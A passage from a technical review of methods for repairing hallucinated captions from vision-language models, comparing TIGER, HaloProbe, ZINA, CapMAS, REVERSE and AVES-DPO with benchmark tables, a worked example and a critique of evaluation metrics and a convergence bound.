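$\alpha$ is the share of claims flagged per round, and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction by which a repair lowers a flagged claim's risk on average. $\beta$ is an upper limit on the average risk that a round's edits add elsewhere, and $\xi$ allows for mistakes in extracting the claims. Only the first term shrinks with each round. With $\alpha=0.2$ and, say, $\varepsilon=0.5$, the second term is ten times $\beta+\xi$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.5, which is about the risk score of the brown dog in the worked example. The theorem concerns TIGER's own scores, so it doesn't account for a false edit that gets a low risk score.

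The model sometimes goes further than the prompt allows. Zhao and colleagues tested TIGER on reports about five disasters, which the model wrote from news, social media posts and images. Average precision rose from 0.65 to 0.96 and recall from 0.60 to 0.65. One repair changed "numerous road closures" to "a 9-mile stretch of Interstate 95 in Dillon County". The new phrase is more useful, but it adds a factual detail, and the original phrase wasn't necessarily wrong.

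### Marking the words to remove

An editor is less likely to change the wrong words if the doubtful ones are marked. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) puts a dollar sign in front of each object that its detector flags as false, and GPT-5 then removes the marked objects.

The detector combines two small neural networks. One uses signals from inside the model that wrote the caption, such as how much attention it paid to parts of the image and how confident it was in each word. The other uses only a mention's position in the caption and how often the object has come up, because false objects tend to appear late and only once. Zohrabi and colleagues trained the first network on data in which true and false mentions were equally common at each position, so that it couldn't simply learn the position. If the first network gives a probability $f$ that the object is real and the second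 gives $g$, the combined probability is

$$
\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}.
$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.3 for two objects. One appears early in the caption and again later, so its $g$ might be 0.95 and its combined probability 0.89. The other appears only once, near the end, so its $g$ might be 0.6 and its combined probability 0.39. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the second object would get a mark.

This detector correctly classified 90.0% of the object mentions in LLaVA-1.5's captions. Labeling every mention correct would give an accuracy of about 84%. The published figures imply that the detector caught roughly 60% of the false mentions, and that about a quarter of the mentions it flagged were of objects that were in the image.

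GPT-5 receives the marked caption without the photo. Its instructions are to remove only the marked objects, to make minimal changes if the result is awkward, and never to replace an object with a new one, such as a refrigerator with a microwave. In the example draft, GPT-5 would probably delete the whole clause about the dog, since "brown" and "sleeps at his feet" make no sense without the dog. "Three" would stay, because HaloProbe checks only objects.

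These are the results for 500 COCO photos, with each model always choosing its most likely next word:

| Model | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.6% → 17.6% | 15.2% → 5.2% | 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Shikra | 53.0% → 15.6% | 15.9% → 5.0% | 72.4 → 73.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 30.6% → 11.8% | 9.8% → 4.1% | 69.4 → 70.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 24.8% → 12.2% | 8.0% → 4.3% | 74.6 → 74.6 |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.6% → 16.6% | 8.7% → 5.1% | 74.5 → 75.7 |

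The reductions in false objects are large, even for the two newer models at the bottom. F1 combines precision (the share of mentioned objects that are real) with recall (the share of real objects that the caption mentions). Precision rose and F1 barely changed, so recall must have fallen. If precision is 100% minus CHAIR-i, recall fell from about 67% to about 62% for LLaVA-1.5 and from about 63% to about 61% for Qwen3-VL.

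Real objects mentioned near the end of a caption are probably the most likely to be flagged by mistake. When Zohrabi and colleagues left position and repetition out of the detector, LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s after editing was 37.4% instead of 17.6%. So the flags depend a good deal on a word's position in the caption, as well as on what the photo shows.

Repetition can also cause an inconsistent edit. If the next sentence in the draft were "The dog looks calm", HaloProbe would score the second "dog" separately, and the repetition would make that mention look more likely to be real. The first "dog" could then be marked while the second is not, and the prompt forbids GPT-5 to remove an unmarked object.

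Zohrabi and colleagues also tried using the detector without an editor. The model wrote five continuations at a time, each about 20 tokens long, and kept the one with the detector's best score. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-s from 52.0% with ordinary beam search to 25.2%, and raised F1 from 74.6 to 76.1. It left more false objects than editing did, but it didn't have to cut words out of finished sentences.

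### Letting ordinary code do the copying

TIGER and HaloProbe both ask a language model to reproduce text that it isn't supposed to change. Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, in *ZINA*, give that job to ordinary code. The models only say which words are wrong and what to write instead. If the wrong passages in a draft are $h_1$ and $h_2$, and $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the text around them, the edit is

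$$
u_0\,h_1\,u_1\,h_2\,u_2\;\longrightarrow\;u_0\,r_1\,u_1\,r_2\,u_2 .
$$

In the example, $h_1$ is "three" and $r_1$ is "two". If $h_2$ is the whole clause about the dog, $r_2$ is empty. The text about the man, his shirt and his coffee stays exactly the same whatever the models do.

ZINA sorts errors into six types. The shares are for GPT-4o's descriptions of detailed photos:

| Type | Example of a correction | Share of errors |
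|---|---|---|
| Object | dog → cat | 30.1% |
| Attribute | blue → red bicycles | 34.7% |
| Number | three → four people | 10.0% |
| Text | a sign reading "Restaurant" → "Welcome" | 12.3% |
| Relation | on the left → on the right | 8.2% |
| Fact (named people and places) | Steve Jobs → Steve Wozniak | 4.6% |

About 70% of these errors aren't wrong objects, so an object detector like HaloProbe's would leave most of them in the text.

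Two fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a detector and a reviewer, find errors in the description and suggest replacements. The detector reads the description, the photo and a human-written caption, and lists each wrong passage with its error type. Code then makes a separate copy of the description for each listed passage, with a tag around that passage. The reviewer reads each tagged copy with the same photo and caption, decides whether the tag is right in context, and suggests a replacement.

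#### VisionHall and its dependency graphs

To train and test the system, Wada and colleagues built a dataset called VisionHall. For its main part, twelve models wrote 6,854 descriptions of 4,759 images, and 211 annotators marked the errors. For editing, the dataset has another 20,000 examples with artificial errors.

Some of the artificial errors depend on others, as real errors often do. For example, a model that mentions apples in a photo that has none may go on to say where they are. Wada and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, insert errors into descriptions in which annotators had found none, and record which errors depended on which. A program turned these records into a directed graph, then made further examples by picking an error at random and removing it along with everything that depended on it. In the draft about the man, removing the dog from the graph would also remove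 its colour and posture, but removing the colour would leave the dog in place.

However, the graphs affect only the training data. When ZINA repairs a description, the reviewer checks each passage in a separate tagged copy of the description, and no rule requires its decisions to be consistent. For example, it could accept the tag on "dog" and reject the one on "brown".

Most of the passages are also very short. In the annotated descriptions, object errors averaged 1.47 words and number errors 1.18. ZINA is therefore well suited to changing "three" to "two" or "left" to "right", but removing the dog is a different kind of edit because it means cutting an eight-word clause.

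#### How well ZINA finds errors

These are F1 scores out of 100 for finding the wrong words and naming the type of error:

| System | Detection F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B without the training | 21.31 |
| One trained model that does everything, without a separate reviewer | 21.91 |
| GPT-4o without the images | 27.02 |
| GPT-4o | 29.37 |
| ZINA | 45.15 |

Training made almost no difference to a single model that had to find the errors, copy the text and insert the tags at once. Splitting up the work more than doubled the score. The single model lacked both the reviewer and the copying by code, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. ZINA also suggested better replacements than GPT-4o, scoring 44.02 against 24.89 on a measure of how close the suggested words are in meaning to the correct ones.

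Every system in the table received the human-written caption. Wada and colleagues supplied it because object detectors and text-recognition tools make too many mistakes to be a reliable reference. But the caption makes the task much easier, because a system can find errors by comparing two texts. GPT-4o lost only 2.35 points when it couldn't see the images. A user with a new photo has no such caption, so these scores don't show how well ZINA would repair a model's description of that photo.

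Even with this help, ZINA still misses many errors. Wada and colleagues suspect the reviewer is too conservative in tagging errors. They also note that running two large models makes the system slow.

#### What happens when a model does the copying

When GPT-4o tagged a description of a railway station, it changed "ticket vending machines" to "ticket machines" in two places, although the original phrase was correct and nobody had asked for the change. That edit hardly affects the meaning, but others might. In GPT-4o's version of a bookshop description, small "books" above the windows light up the display, while ZINA's copy has small "lights" there. ZINA had corrected "posters" in the windows to "books", so GPT-4o may have found the same error and applied the correction to the wrong noun.

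Copying by code rules out this kind of drift, but the replacement can still be false or clash with the words around it. If the draft said "a dog sleeps" and the replacement for "a dog" were "two dogs", the code would produce "two dogs sleeps".

### Rewriting from lists of facts and non-facts

*Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) presents CapMAS, which corrects a caption using both the claims judged true and those judged false. In the pipeline, as *A Glance Is All You Need* describes it, a vision-language model writes five captions of the same photo, and a language model merges them and splits the result into single claims. The vision-language model then judges each claim as true or false. Finally, the language model receives the merged caption with lists of facts and non-facts, and removes whatever isn't factual.

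For the example draft, the facts would be the man, his red shirt, his coffee and the presence of trucks. The non-facts would be the number of trucks and everything about the dog. Such a list makes clear what has to stay. But the editor can't see the photo, and it can't get the right number from "there are three trucks" on the list of non-facts, so it can only write "trucks" or guess. A claim that the splitter missed would appear on neither list, so the editor would have no verdict on it.

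The choice of editor seems to matter much less than the quality of the verdicts. For captions by LLaVA and InternVL, the small LLaMA-3-8B gave nearly the same results as GPT-4. But when weaker vision-language models checked GPT-4V's captions, they rejected many things that GPT-4V had described correctly, and the captions lost considerable true content. With the stronger InternVL-Chat-V1.5 as the checker, coverage held up and accuracy still improved.

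*A Glance Is All You Need* compared CapMAS with a single caption from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 photos:

| | Single caption | CapMAS |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a judge model found supported | 78.8% | 84.7% |
| Questions about the photo that the caption answers | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Average length | 348 words | 190 words |
| Time per photo | 8.7 s | 115.3 s |

The captions became much shorter but could still be used to answer at least as many questions, so most of the removed text was probably repetition and speculation. However, CapMAS starts from five merged captions, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the rewriting step. In another count in the same paper, only 76.6% of CapMAS's claims were supported, which is below the single caption's figure in the table.

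Some unsupported inferences also remained after editing. One repaired caption still called a mountain viewpoint "likely a popular hiking or nature-watching spot". The verifier may have accepted this claim because it is plausible, or the editor may have left it in even though the verifier had flagged it.

### Backing up and writing the phrase again

The systems above edit a finished text. In REVERSE, the model checks each phrase right after writing it. If the phrase looks doubtful, the model goes back and tries again before the error can lead to others.

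In *Generate, but Verify*, Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to use three extra tokens. One marks the start of a phrase that can be checked against the image. The other two mark its end, one for when the model is confident in the phrase and one for when it isn't. The training data had 3.8 million correct answers and 2.9 million with artificial errors. Each wrong answer stopped after the false phrase. The training objective excluded the words inside that phrase so that the model would learn to mark errors without learning to write them.

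The trained model rarely closes a phrase as unconfident, even when the phrase is false. REVERSE therefore doesn't wait for that token to appear, and steps in as soon as its probability passes a threshold, which for LLaVA-1.5 is only 0.003. It then proceeds as follows:

1. The model returns to the end of the last confident phrase and continues from there with more randomness. The prompt now includes a hint that lists the doubtful phrases.
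2. If ten attempts fail, the model returns to the end of the previous sentence.
3. After 50 attempts in total, it keeps what it has, and the user gets a warning that the text contains an error it couldn't correct.

Suppose the model has just written "three trucks" in the example. It would return to "holds a coffee" and might continue with "beside two trucks". If it then wrote "a brown dog", it would back up again before writing "sleeps at his feet", so it wouldn't have to remove those words. The model leaves the text before the return point unchanged and rewrites everything after it. This means REVERSE can't repair a caption that another model has already finished.

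Wu and colleagues tested two thresholds on LLaVA-1.5. The last column comes from AMBER, the benchmark of full descriptions:

| Version | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Objects in the image that the description covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 51.0% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.003 | 37.0% | 10.3% | 52.2% |
| REVERSE, threshold 0.0003 | 13.6% | 6.1% | 26.9% |

The usual threshold cut false objects by about a third without reducing coverage. The stricter threshold removed far more, but the descriptions covered only about half as much of what was in the photo. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CHAIR-s fell from 45.8% to 39.4% with almost no change in coverage.

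Most of the improvement on AMBER comes from backing up and retrying doubtful phrases. Training alone barely changed the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that contained a hallucination, from 36.4% to 36.3%. Retrying doubtful phrases lowered it to 30.5%. The hint in the prompt hardly affected that share, but it raised coverage from 51.0% to 52.2%.

The model backtracked on 63% of about 1,000 AMBER photos, and Wu and colleagues report that this never turned a correct phrase into a false one. On questions about images, the model's caution raised accuracy from 17.1% to 31.8% when the question had a false premise, but lowered it from 39.5% to 31.5% when the answer was just hard to see.

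### What an edit can break

Editing only the flagged text can break a sentence's grammar, which is the easiest problem to fix. Deleting "dog" can leave an adjective without a noun, and replacing "three" with "one" in "three trucks" leaves "one trucks". TIGER's and HaloProbe's prompts both allow small changes to fix such errors. This also risks drift from the original text, because the prompts leave the amount of smoothing to the model.

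Pronouns are more dangerous, because the sentence can stay grammatical. Suppose the draft went on to say, "He has tied it to the nearest truck." After the clause about the dog is gone, the text reads:

> A man in a red shirt holds a coffee beside two trucks. He has tied it to the nearest truck.

The edited text now says that the man has tied his coffee to a truck. The second sentence is wrong because it was left unchanged when the text before it changed. Replacing a word can cause the same problem. If a later sentence says that the third truck is blue, changing "three" to "two" at the start makes the text contradict itself.

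Conclusions that depend on a deleted claim are the hardest to catch. If the draft ended with "so he is probably out for a walk", that sentence would still make sense after the claim about the dog was deleted, but the reason for it would be gone. An editor shouldn't always delete such a conclusion, since something else in the photo might support it. A verifier has to judge it again without the deleted claim.

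A system could find many of these cases by storing, for each claim, the words it came from and the claims it depends on. Splitting already resolves pronouns, so the claim behind "He has tied it" would name the dog. Deleting the claim that the dog exists would then flag the claims about its colour, its posture and the tied lead for the same edit. The systems described here have parts of this but don't use them to plan the edit. TIGER links claims about the same entity, but the links are undirected and used only for scoring. ZINA's graphs are directed but aren't kept after training.

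With such links, the editor could also work on larger pieces of text without giving up ZINA's main advantage. Code would copy every sentence not linked to a flagged claim, and a model would rewrite only the linked ones. In the example, the model would rewrite both sentences, since the second is also about the dog. In a ten-sentence caption, it might rewrite two. The model could still add something false to the sentences it rewrites, so the system would have to re-check them.

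## Keeping new unsupported details out of the repaired text

Suppose an editor turns the example draft into "A man in a red shirt holds a steaming coffee beside two white delivery trucks." The edit removes the dog and corrects the number of trucks, but it also adds four claims, any of which could be a new hallucination: that there are two trucks, that they are white, that they are delivery trucks, and that the coffee is steaming.

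### Where new claims come from

A replacement value can be a guess, as when an editor that can't see the photo changes "three trucks" to "two". An editor that can see the photo has to recount the trucks, which the model miscounted the first time. Alqahtani and colleagues give their judge model an invented example of a bad replacement, in which the draft has a man on a bench with a bicycle beside him and the rewrite puts him "beside a motorcycle in a park".

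Deleting a clause often leaves the text short and flat. When a language model then smooths the sentence, it can add words that usually go with the nouns, such as "steaming" with "coffee" or "delivery" with "truck".

An editor may also add details to make up for lost length. TIGER's repair prompt tells the model to preserve its overall answer to the original request, which for COCO photos is "Please describe this image in detail." A caption that has lost two sentences meets that request less well.

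Finally, an editor can copy a tool's mistake into the text. Zhao and colleagues ran Woodpecker's procedure on Qwen2.5-Omni, with instructions to make the caption agree with the detector's results. CHAIR-s rose from 7.0% to 10.0%, a rise of about three times the variation between runs. If CHAIR-s measures the share of captions with at least one false object, deletions alone can't raise it, so the procedure probably added false objects to some captions. However, the procedure lowered CHAIR-s on all three commercial models in the same study.

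### How often correction causes errors

Few studies have directly measured how often repair adds unsupported details. Yin and colleagues noted in 2023 that little work had measured how correction affects an answer, and the clearest count since then is for medical text, not images.

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against passages from the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the ones it refuted, for up to three rounds. They ran this 1,920 times with different search settings and audited every claim refuted in the first check. After grouping repeats, they had 160 distinct claims. Only 59 were hallucinations, while 75 were correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted. (The other 26 followed a different source or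 an older guideline.)

| What happened to the claim | 59 hallucinations | 75 correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ended up correct | 38 | 18 |
| Became weaker but defensible | 8 | 17 |
| Correction introduced an error | 4 | 15 |
| Unchanged, unresolved or mixed | 9 | 25 |

Most of the harm came from false alarms. When a verifier rejects a correct claim, the editor has no better value to substitute, so a substantive change is likely to be wrong. A second, stronger judge would not have flagged 45.5% of the cases in which correction did harm, so checking with that judge before editing could have prevented them.

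Correction still helped overall. It fixed 64% of the hallucinations and spoiled 20% of the correct claims. At those rates, editing a claim does more good than harm on average if its chance of being wrong is above about 24%, and 37% of the flagged claims were hallucinations.

The final answers contained 49 genuine errors that the verifier still refuted. Correction had introduced 17 of them (35%), and 26 were original hallucinations that it failed to fix. This count excludes new errors that the verifier accepted. A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims from the first check without seeing the verdicts, and the results implied that about 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong. The errors were close to correct, such as a threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A wrong replacement value is often close to correct too, so the verifier could easily accept it.

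The quality of a repair also depends on the model doing the editing. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, showed four models the flagged claims in their own explanations and asked them to rewrite the text. GPT-5.4-mini's rewrites had 53% fewer claims that contradicted the medical references, while those of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B showed no measurable improvement. All four models removed most of the self-contradictions they were shown, but none measurably lowered its overall rate. Llama introduced new self-contradictions at about twice the rate of the others. The automatic judge agreed with people least on this type of error, so this comparison is rough.

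The evidence on images is less direct. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observed in *SC-Captioner* that models asked to correct their own captions may remove correct descriptions and add hallucinations. Alqahtani and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5 to repair rejected descriptions without adding unsupported claims. This instruction alone didn't make the repairs reliable, since GPT-4.1-mini approved only 244 of 473 (52%) in one version and 746 of 1,063 (70%) in another. GPT-4.1-mini could reject a repair for adding unsupported claims, keeping the original error or losing correct content, so the number of failures due to new claims is unknown.

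### Three standards

How much freedom an editor should have depends on how far one can trust the evidence for new claims. These are three possible standards, applied to the example on the assumption that the trucks are white:

| Standard | What the editor may do | Repaired text |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion only | Remove words | A man in a red shirt holds a coffee beside trucks. |
| Verified replacement | Also replace a rejected value with one that separate evidence confirms | A man in a red shirt holds a coffee beside two trucks. |
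| Checked additions | Also add details that pass the verifier | A man in a red shirt holds a coffee beside two white trucks. |

A deletion-only rule is the easiest to enforce, because a program can check that the new text contains only words from the draft, in the same order. Zohrabi and colleagues come close to this rule in HaloProbe, whose prompt allows only small grammatical changes besides removing the marked objects. The rule suits cases where a false detail does more harm than a missing one. It isn't completely safe, though, because deleting words can create a new claim. For example, removing "a statue of" from "a statue of a horse" leaves "a horse."

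Replacing a wrong number with a verified one keeps more information than reducing the claim to "trucks", which is little help to a reader who needs to know how many there are. The new value has to come from a detector, a measurement or a separate question, not from the editor. The results from Masimov and colleagues suggest that the evidence for the new value should also be stronger than the evidence for the old one. Otherwise, a false alarm can lead the editor to replace a right number with a wrong one.

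If an editor may add details that pass a verifier, it can supply something important that the draft left out, such as a step in front of a blind reader. But false details can also pass. Suppose the editor adds five details per caption, 10% of them are false, and the verifier catches 60% of the false ones. Each caption then gains $5\times0.1\times0.4=0.2$ false details on average, or one for every five captions. Allowing checked additions makes sense if readers need the extra detail and the verifier is good at judging that kind of claim.

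### Re-checking the new claims

One procedure can enforce all three standards:

1. Split the repaired text into claims, using the same splitter as for the draft.
2. Match each claim to the draft's claims.
3. Send every unmatched claim to the verifier.
4. Delete or revert whatever fails, or whatever the chosen standard doesn't allow.

Suppose the two trucks in the photo are white, with no lettering or cargo to show what they are for, and the coffee has a lid on it. The re-check of the new sentence would go like this:

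| Claim | In the draft? | New verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man is present | yes | not needed | keep |
| His shirt is red | yes | not needed | keep |
| He holds a coffee | yes | not needed | keep |
| He is beside trucks | yes | not needed | keep |
| There are two trucks | no, the draft had three | supported | keep, unless the standard is deletion only |
| The trucks are white | no | supported | keep only if the standard allows additions |
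| They are delivery trucks | no | unsupported | delete |
| The coffee is steaming | no | unsupported | delete |

The verifier has to check only four of the eight claims. The other four keep their earlier verdicts, so a flagged claim that remains in the text after the edit stays flagged.

Matching should be strict, because a wrong match lets a new claim through unchecked, while a missed match only adds one extra verification. A similarity measure may score "two trucks" and "three trucks" as nearly identical, so when Masimov and colleagues grouped claims for their audit, they never matched two claims that differed in a number. Zhang and colleagues make a similar comparison during training. They extract the objects, attributes and relations from the first and corrected captions, find what the model added or removed, and reward or penalise the model according to a human-edited reference caption.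 A new photo has no such reference, so a repair system needs a verifier instead.

The system should revert a failed edit only if the draft's wording was sound. If the editor changed "red shirt" to "maroon shirt" without being asked, the system should restore "red". But if the draft's "three trucks" was already found to be wrong and the editor's "two trucks" also fails the check, the safe choice is to drop the number and write "trucks".

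The re-check can also catch the broken pronoun from the earlier example, where removing the dog makes "it" in "He has tied it to the nearest truck" refer to the coffee. The splitter would turn that sentence into "The man has tied the coffee to the nearest truck", which matches nothing in the draft, so the verifier would treat it as a new claim and could reject it.

The procedure still depends on its splitter and verifier. If the splitter omits "steaming" from the claims, or the model that generated the word also verifies it as correct, the word stays in the text.

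### AVES-DPO's deliberate additions

In *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) deliberately add details and then check them. Their system, AVES-DPO, pairs each hallucinated draft with a corrected description to create preference-training data for LLaVA-1.5.

The system first extracts the objects, attributes and relations from the draft. Two detectors look for each object, and two Qwen3-VL models decide when the detectors disagree. The Qwen3-VL models also judge attributes and relations, and can suggest replacements from a fixed list. The system keeps a replacement only if both models suggest it. LLaVA then removes or replaces the false details. Up to this point, the process is similar to verified replacement.

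In the next stage, LLaVA expands the corrected text with visible details that the text doesn't mention. Its prompt lists the objects already found to be absent and instructs it not to mention them. The system then checks the expanded text and sends it back for correction if it finds a hallucination. It does this up to three times for the 7B model and up to five times for the 13B model, and discards any text that never passes.

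Discarding failures works for training data, but a user who asked for a description needs an answer. A user-facing system could fall back on the corrected text from before the expansion.

The check also covers less than the expansion does. Its word lists contain 148 objects, 38 attributes and 17 relations. They include "truck" and "white" but not "steaming", "delivery" or "holding", so claims that use those last three words apparently go unchecked. The lists also contain no numbers. Lim and colleagues leave out scenes with several objects of the same kind, which would exclude the example photo, with its two trucks.

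Repeating the check gives a persistent error more chances to get through. Suppose the model always adds a false detail when describing a certain kind of photo, and the verifier misses it 20% of the time, independently in each round. Then 49% of these texts would have passed after three rounds ($1-0.8^3$), and 67% after five.

Lim and colleagues tested the quality of the finished pairs by having GPT-4o compare the two texts in 500 of them. GPT-4o rated the corrected text better in 87.1% of pairs and the draft better in 11.3%. So it rated about one in nine corrected texts, all of which had passed the check, worse than a draft in which the system had found a hallucination.

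Training on these texts lowered the 7B model's CHAIR-s from 51.4% to 12.2%. However, its descriptions also covered fewer of the objects in an image, down from 50.5% to 40.8%, although the expansion stage was meant to keep descriptions detailed. This may be because texts with few added details pass the check more easily, so the training data is skewed towards cautious descriptions.

### Facts that TIGER adds

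TIGER's repair prompt forbids new factual details, but the model still adds some. When it looks at the image again and adds correct facts that are missing from the observation graph, Zhao and colleagues present this as a strength.

They tested this on 1,000 COCO photos. For each photo, they extracted reference facts from five human captions and counted a fact in the model's output as correct if its similarity to a reference fact was at least 0.55. Repaired captions had fewer wrong facts and more correct ones than unrepaired captions, including more correct facts that the observation graph lacked. Deleting facts can't increase the number of correct ones, so TIGER must have added or replaced some facts, unless rewording alone made more of them match the reference facts.

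The threshold is too low to show that the added facts were right. TIGER's similarity score is at least 0.67 when two fields match. If the human captions yield (trucks, count, 2), then (trucks, count, 3) counts as correct. A blue shirt can likewise be accepted as a match for a red one. The test also counts a true detail as wrong if nothing in the human captions is similar enough to it.

The earlier study of disaster reports has a better reference, the CrisisFACTS benchmark, for which human assessors have listed the important facts. Each of the five reports drew on six images and one peak day's news and posts. For the hurricane, the observation graph alone had 387 facts. Precision is the share of a report's facts that match the assessors' list, and recall is the share of the list that the report covers.

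| Disaster | Precision before → after | Recall before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 0.679 → 1.000 | 0.631 → 0.679 |
| Wildfire | 0.714 → 0.962 | 0.583 → 0.652 |
| Flood | 0.623 → 0.943 | 0.661 → 0.707 |
| Explosion | 0.583 → 0.909 | 0.552 → 0.594 |
| Tornado | 0.654 → 0.978 | 0.587 → 0.618 |
| Average | 0.65 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.65 |

Deletion alone could explain the higher precision but not the higher recall, so the repaired reports must contain correct facts that the drafts lacked. In one report, "in some areas" became "Creston, North Carolina". An editor limited to verified replacement would have left the original phrase alone because it was vague rather than false. Only the third standard, checked additions, allows this change.

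TIGER's results come close to what that standard aims for, but its procedure doesn't meet it. TIGER re-examines only the riskiest claims in each round, so a new claim outside that group stays in the text without further checking. It also returns the text from the last round without scoring it, so details added in that round go unchecked. If every remaining claim has a risk below 0.3, TIGER stops early, and in that case it has scored the whole text. But a score below 0.3 doesn't rule out a wrong value that resembles the right one.

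Closing this gap would take one more extraction call after the last round and a verification for each unmatched claim. For five rounds, the extra extraction would raise the number of calls from 12 to 13, not counting the verifications.

These results may not carry over to photo captions. A town's name usually appears in the news or posts, so the model can copy it, but a photo seldom has any text about whether a coffee is steaming. The study is also small, with one report per disaster from a single model.

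### What TIGER's risk bound guarantees

TIGER's convergence theorem, introduced with its repair prompt, might seem to guarantee that repair removes more error than it adds.

The proof follows a single round. Because TIGER flags the riskiest share $\alpha$ of the claims, these carry at least a share $\alpha$ of the total risk $R^{(t)}$. Repair lowers their risk by at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ on average, so the total falls by at least $\alpha\varepsilon R^{(t)}$, before side effects ($\beta$) and extraction errors ($\xi$) add to it:

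$$
\mathbb{E}[R^{(t+1)}]\le(1-\alpha\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}[R^{(t)}]+\beta+\xi .
$$

Repeating this for $T$ rounds gives the theorem's bound, $(1-\alpha\varepsilon)^T R^{(0)}+(\beta+\xi)/(\alpha\varepsilon)$.

Suppose $\alpha=0.2$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\beta+\xi=0.1$ and the draft's total risk is 3. After five rounds, the bound is

$$
0.9^5\times3+\frac{0.1}{0.1}=1.77+1=2.77,
$$

which is only 8% below the starting value. Applying the one-round inequality five times gives a tighter bound of 2.18, because the theorem replaces a sum over five rounds with one over infinitely many.

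The theorem assumes that the harm from side effects is bounded, but doesn't prove that it is small. Some bound always exists for a text of limited length. With $\lambda=0.5$, each claim has a risk of at most 1.5, so the total for a text with 20 claims is at most 30. A bound that large is useless, and even with $\beta+\xi=0.4$, the inequality would allow the total to rise from 3 to 3.1 in one round. Zhao and colleagues give no measured values for $\varepsilon$, $\beta$ or $\xi$.

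The proof defines side effects as risk added to the remaining claims, which excludes new claims. It therefore counts the risk of a new claim such as "the coffee is steaming" in $\xi$, the term for extraction errors, even if the extraction was perfect.

The assumption about $\varepsilon$ also conflicts with the repair prompt. The assumption requires the risk of every flagged claim to fall on average, but the prompt has the model keep flagged claims that the image supports, and the scores of those claims usually stay the same.

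Even a total risk of zero wouldn't mean that the text is good, because an empty text has no claims and therefore no risk. Deleting a true claim usually lowers the total too, because a claim has zero risk only if it matches an observed fact perfectly and conflicts with none. In the worked example, deleting the true claim about the coffee would lower the total by 0.25. Adding a correct fact that the observation graph lacks raises the total, so the theorem counts as harm any such facts that TIGER recovers. TIGER's early-stopping version uses the average risk per claim instead. Deleting a true claim doesn't always lower that average, but padding the text with low-risk claims would.

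## Measuring what a repair gained and lost

An error score can fall because a repair fixed errors, because it deleted true claims along with the false ones, or because it padded the text with safe statements. An empty caption has no errors at all. Judging a repair therefore takes at least four quantities. In this table, false claims include unsupported ones:

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
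| False claims removed | The share of the draft's false claims that are gone from the repaired text |
| True claims kept | The share of the draft's true claims that are still in the repaired text |
| New claims | The number of claims that the draft didn't make, and the share of them that are true |
| Other text changed | The number of words added, removed or replaced outside the flagged passages |

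The flagged passages in the example draft are "three" and the clause about the dog. As before, suppose that both trucks are white, that nothing shows what they are for, and that the coffee has a lid. These are three possible repairs:

- Deletion: "A man in a red shirt holds a coffee beside trucks."
- Replacement: "A man in a red shirt holds a coffee beside two trucks."
- Free rewrite: "A man in a red shirt holds a steaming coffee beside two white delivery trucks."

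| | Deletion | Replacement | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims removed | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| True claims kept | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| New claims | none | 1, which is true | 4, of which 2 are true |
| Other words changed | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All three repairs would get a perfect score on a test that checked only the draft's own claims. The free rewrite makes the most true claims, six compared with five for the replacement and four for the deletion, but it also adds two hallucinations.

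Counting changed words is useful when somebody has already approved the wording, because it detects rephrasing that doesn't change the claims. But it can't replace counting new claims. A program that compares the two texts might treat "two white delivery" as a single replacement for "three" and report "steaming" as the only other change.

Getting these numbers requires someone to judge the claims in both versions. If the verifier that guided the repair also does the scoring, it will count its own mistakes as correct. Raw counts are more informative than a net gain, so it helps that Mao and colleagues separate corrected answers from over-corrected ones.

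### What CHAIR and similarity scores miss

All three repairs lower CHAIR-i from 1/3 to 0, because CHAIR counts only 80 kinds of object, and "steaming", "white" and "delivery" aren't among them. CHAIR would also miss most of the errors that Wada and colleagues counted in GPT-4o's descriptions.

CHAIR also tends to improve when captions get shorter. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports about ten times as much hallucination in InstructBLIP's long captions as in its short ones. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), a method that lowered CHAIR also cut the average caption from 61.1 words to 29.6. The share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell from 0.78 to 0.70. CHAIR still improved when both versions had the same length limit, but the method's captions remained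 shorter, so this comparison doesn't fully separate accuracy from brevity.

One remedy is to divide by length. *Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports

$$
100\cdot\frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{tokens generated}},
$$

which was 1.12 for LLaVA-1.5 with ordinary decoding. A caption can't improve this rate just by stopping early, unless the part it leaves out has more errors than the rest. But padding improves it, and cutting an empty phrase such as "The image shows" makes it slightly worse.

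Scores that compare whole texts barely change when "three" becomes "two", so Wada and colleagues compare individual passages in ZINA. BERTScore has another problem on COCO, where the human captions are usually one short sentence. Removing true details that the human writers didn't mention can make a long description more similar to those captions and raise its score.

### Attribution and preservation

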